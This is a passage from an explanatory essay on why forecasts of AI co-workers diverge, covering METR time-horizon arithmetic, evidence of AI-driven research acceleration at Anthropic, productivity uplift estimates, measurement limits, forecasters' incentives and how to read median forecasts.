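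Customers might still have to wait, because a developer could keep such a system for its own research. The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the authors are urging developers to do so.

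## Why the forecasts are so far apart

Two people who agree on what today's agents can do can still differ by six years on when AI co-workers will arrive. A forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend depends on a few numbers, and some of the most important are judgements.

### The arithmetic behind a date

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time until they reach a target is

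**time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)**

Faisal reports that the best models succeed half the time on tasks of about a week's work, so this calculation uses 40 hours as the current horizon. If the target is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to grow about 4.2-fold, or 2.1 doublings. The table starts from METR's November 2026 update and uses Ord's constant-failure-rate formula for success rates above 50%.

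| What the agent must do | Doublings | If they take 3.6 months each | If they take 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long tasks half the time | 2.1 | 7 months (July 2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Complete them 90% of the time | 4.8 | 17 months (April 2028) | 33 months (September 2029) |
| Complete them 99% of the time | 8.2 | 29 months (spring 2029) | 57 months (August 2031) |
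| The same, if untidy work cuts the horizon tenfold | 11.5 | 41 months (spring 2030) | 80 months (summer 2033) |

Every date in the table starts from the same measurement. The dates span a range that includes many of the published forecasts, such as Dwarkesh Patel's 2032. Andrej Karpathy's forecast of ten years and Ege Erdil's of 2045 fall outside that range, so Karpathy and Erdil must expect obstacles that the formula leaves out.

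The current horizon matters least. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* rightly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, but the choice of target matters at least as much as the slope, and nobody can measure what the target should be. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 that he cut the 80% horizon that AI would need to replace a leading developer's programmers from three years to one. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

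The 99% standard is probably too strict for a colleague. Few people complete 99 out of 100 month-long projects to their manager's satisfaction, and managers usually check the work along the way. The 90% row is a fairer test, and 99% suits an unsupervised agent. But the tenfold cut for untidy work could be too small. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real research at OpenAI and Google suggested a gap of more than thirtyfold, which would add six months at the faster pace.

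### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

The formula also assumes that models improve at untidy work as fast as they do at the software tasks METR measures. People who expect this can point out that tasks requiring judgement include plenty of checkable work. A market analysis needs correct sums, real sources and a complete list of competitors, and a model that handles these reliably removes many of the reasons to reject the report. Models also became noticeably better at designing AI evaluations in a year, though no program can score such designs. When METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025, models' time horizons differed widely between fields but were growing at similar rates.

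One argument against early arrival is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and tasks that require judgement rarely provide one. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may therefore not extend to these tasks. In Hong's tests, the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index still fell short of its employee standard.

Both sides accept that agents lag on judgement tasks compared with software, but they disagree about whether the gap is a fixed delay or keeps growing. Suppose the horizon on judgement tasks is now four hours, a tenth of the horizon on software. It must double 5.4 times to reach a month at 50% success. That would take 19 months if it doubles as fast as the software horizon, 38 months if it doubles every seven months, and more than five years if it doubles once a year.

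METR's few judgement tasks produce ratings instead of time horizons, so they can't show which of these rates is right. A slower rate for judgement seems more likely, since the clearest acceleration is in fields where programs can score the work. If so, AI accounts clerks would arrive well before AI market analysts.

### Whether a co-worker has to learn on the job

Patel and Karpathy put their dates in the 2030s largely because today's agents don't learn from experience as an employee does. After a few months, a clerk who matches a firm's invoices knows which supplier always bills twice in March, whom to call about it and which small mismatches the manager ignores. She didn't learn these things from instructions, and she couldn't write them all down. An agent that starts each task afresh needs someone to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. Anson Ho gave Claude about forty comments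 on an article and got a new draft with new problems, which is roughly what we would expect if Patel is right.

The reply, which fits Greg Brockman's experience at OpenAI, is that notes and long contexts can give an agent most of what a human worker gains from experience. Notes even have an advantage, because a hundred copies of an agent can read them on the same day, and the next model can use them too. But somebody has to keep them current, as OpenAI found with its own written instructions.

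METR's original time-horizon paper found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to do the same jobs on METR's code. If an agent never gains that familiarity with a firm's work, its time horizon measured against experienced staff is shorter by the same factor. Making up the difference would take another 8 to 15 months at the faster doubling time, or 16 to 29 months at the slower one.

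Even that penalty is probably too large for long tasks. A contractor who needs a month to learn the code might take two months to finish a one-month project, but is very unlikely to take eighteen. The penalty would then be about one doubling.

If the lack of learning is only a handicap, it delays co-workers by months or perhaps a couple of years. Patel's date depends on the stronger claim that an agent that doesn't improve with experience can't do some jobs at all, however good its notes are. If that is true, extending METR's trend won't give a date, because METR's tasks are self-contained and don't measure whether an agent learns from one to the next. The date would depend on when somebody invents a better way for models to learn, which is much harder to predict. Firms could test the claim by recording whether an agent's tenth set of invoices takes less time to check than its first.

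### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI makes AI research faster, each doubling could take less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the hardest target in the table would be 25 months away instead of 41. If each took 10% longer instead, it would be 72 months away.

In the faster version, the doublings get short so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. Disagreement about this kind of curve can lead to vastly different dates, which Lifland and colleagues gave as one reason for relying less on time horizons.

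The best outside evidence of a speed-up in AI R&D is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

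Much of the public case comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's results.

| Growth of the index since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
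| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, but described that estimate as substantially uncertain. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

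Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public is left with an expert opinion that gives a wide range, and some benchmark data that support a smaller or larger effect depending on the analysis. This is still better than a company's word alone, and it is strong evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, but it is less informative about how much of the speedup AI caused.

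Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, draws two conclusions of different strength. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, strongly shortens his expected time until AI can fully automate AI research, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. That depends on a loop with three links:

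1. A more capable model does more, or better, research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, even if the supply of computing stays the same.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

METR's report made the first link look much stronger to Davidson and the third slightly stronger. He still thinks the second could slow progress, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Some economists think this shortage would prevent extra labour from helping much. Davidson considers that view refuted, because progress roughly doubled while growth in computing didn't accelerate. But the shortage could still limit progress later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip. He expects automated AI research to make progress two or three times as fast, even if it never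 leads to runaway progress.

The forecast dates also depend on how much AI already speeds up programmers. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a simple model in which AI's help to programmers grows exponentially. An "uplift" of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and AI's added part is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed that the added part doubles every five months and that AI could replace a leading developer's programmers at an uplift of 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, the added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

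In April, staff at Anthropic reported an uplift of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. METR's earlier trials found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though they probably missed the most active AI users. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a true fourfold uplift is very unlikely. With an uplift that large, Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Output figures are also hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

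### What could slow progress down

For a time, developers could improve models with unusually little extra compute by scaling up reinforcement learning, because it began as a tiny share of training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, another tenfold increase in it requires almost ten times as many chips. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected this to lengthen the doubling time back to seven months by the end of the year.

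Progress on METR's tasks hasn't slowed. In August 2025 Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 estimate is about 110 days, although METR had changed its tasks. A slowdown could still come. If AI now does much of the research, it may be offsetting weaker gains from reinforcement learning, and the trend would look smooth until one of the two changed.

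The computing used for training can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely, especially since customers need chips too. How much this delays a forecast depends on how demanding its target is. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then returns to seven months, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time still arrives in July 2027, but the hardest target in the table moves from spring 2030 to the middle of 2032. People who expect less of a co-worker can therefore accept these limits without changing their forecasts.

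Developers could also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei, in an essay on September 12, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic's later delays were short, but a long pause by all the leading developers would push most of these dates back by the length of the pause. A pause on releases alone would delay when customers get a model, but not necessarily when it is built.

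### Capability has no agreed unit

Anyone who says that progress has doubled must choose a scale, like temperature, on which equal steps mean equal gains. Exam scores are not such a scale, because going from 90% to 100% may take far more learning than going from 40% to 50%.

Although time horizons are measured in hours, which are real units, the size of an advance depends on whether it is counted in hours or in doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was more than twice as long as that of Opus 4.5, so this one update added more hours than all previous AI progress. But it was only slightly more than one doubling, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Nobody knows which count reflects capability, and Fithian found that even the doublings differ in difficulty.

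Capability indexes don't measure ability in hours, but they have a similar weakness. Their makers have to assume how a model's chance of success rises with its ability, and that assumption partly determines how much improvement one point represents. The tests also change over time, and many of the newer ones cover programming, mathematics and long reasoning, where recent models are strongest. Part of the acceleration that appears on several measures from 2024 could therefore come from the change in tests. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on such an index, so the same doubt applies to it.

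Converting one scale into another can produce large errors. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's index score into 2.9 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. The figure couldn't be checked against METR's chart, whose measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. But the later GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week on METR's harder tasks, so 87 hours was probably at least double the true figure.

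Tests also run out of hard tasks just when forecasters need them, because month-long tasks are expensive to write and time. Cotra gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the faster pace. A forecaster could therefore place the model almost anywhere within a year of the trend. Kinniment and colleagues replaced the nearly exhausted test suite in November, but still warned in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

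### What outsiders can't see, and what forecasters stand to gain

Most people forecast from public models, which are older and weaker than the ones developers use themselves. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could plausibly argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of the company's internal models rule that out. A forecast based on public models may therefore be too late about when developers will have an AI capable of being a co-worker, but right about when they will release it.

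Companies' own statements only partly resolve the disagreement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

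AI companies do not always exaggerate their progress. Anthropic played down the speed-up in its public wording even though it was preparing to sell shares and investors like fast progress. Perhaps the company was unsure, or a higher figure would have raised questions about safety. Executives who forecast AI co-workers usually sell the models that would power them, so they have a reason to name an early date. But it is hard to know how large the resulting bias is, or even whether it makes a particular forecast too early or too late.

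Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants governments and developers to slow down, and early dates make that more urgent. Erdil gave one of the latest dates while launching an AI company. METR takes no payment from developers, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

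A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a good reason to ask for their assumptions and check them against the evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether the date is right. Karpathy's forecast of ten years and Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 would deserve the same scrutiny if each held the other's job.

### How to read a median with a wide interval

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project used the same model, each with their own assumptions, to forecast when an AI able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company would exist. Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which each forecaster gave such an AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, if development went as fast as technically feasible.

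| Forecaster | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median was January 2030, but he considered a wide range of dates plausible. He gave the AI a 40% chance of arriving between June 2027 and January 2030, and another 40% chance of arriving in the four decades after that. The late dates allow for the possibility that current methods stall and researchers need new ones. A few very late outcomes would make the average much later than the median, so the two shouldn't be compared.

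The medians also make the forecasters' views of the near future look further apart than they were. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, but each saw about a one-in-ten chance of success by mid-2027 or earlier. They disagreed most about how long success could take if it didn't come soon.

One outcome can favour one forecaster over another, even though it can't prove such a forecast wrong. If development continues at full speed and there is still no such AI in April 2030, an outcome to which Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance and Lifland nearly 50%, the result would count almost five to one in Lifland's favour. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is a smaller example. In January Cotra expected a 24-hour time horizon, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The November figure of about a working week is close to the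 top of that range. A good forecaster should be surprised by that much about one year in five.

A buyer usually needs the probability for a particular date, but a median forecast gives only the date by which the probability reaches 50%. A software company deciding in August 2026 whether to sign a three-year outsourcing contract would have wanted to know the chance that AI could replace its programmers before August 2029. That chance was well over 50% on Kokotajlo's forecast for leading developers, slightly over 50% on Halstead's, and somewhat under 50% on Lifland's. Any of the three would have been a good reason to ask for an early-exit clause.
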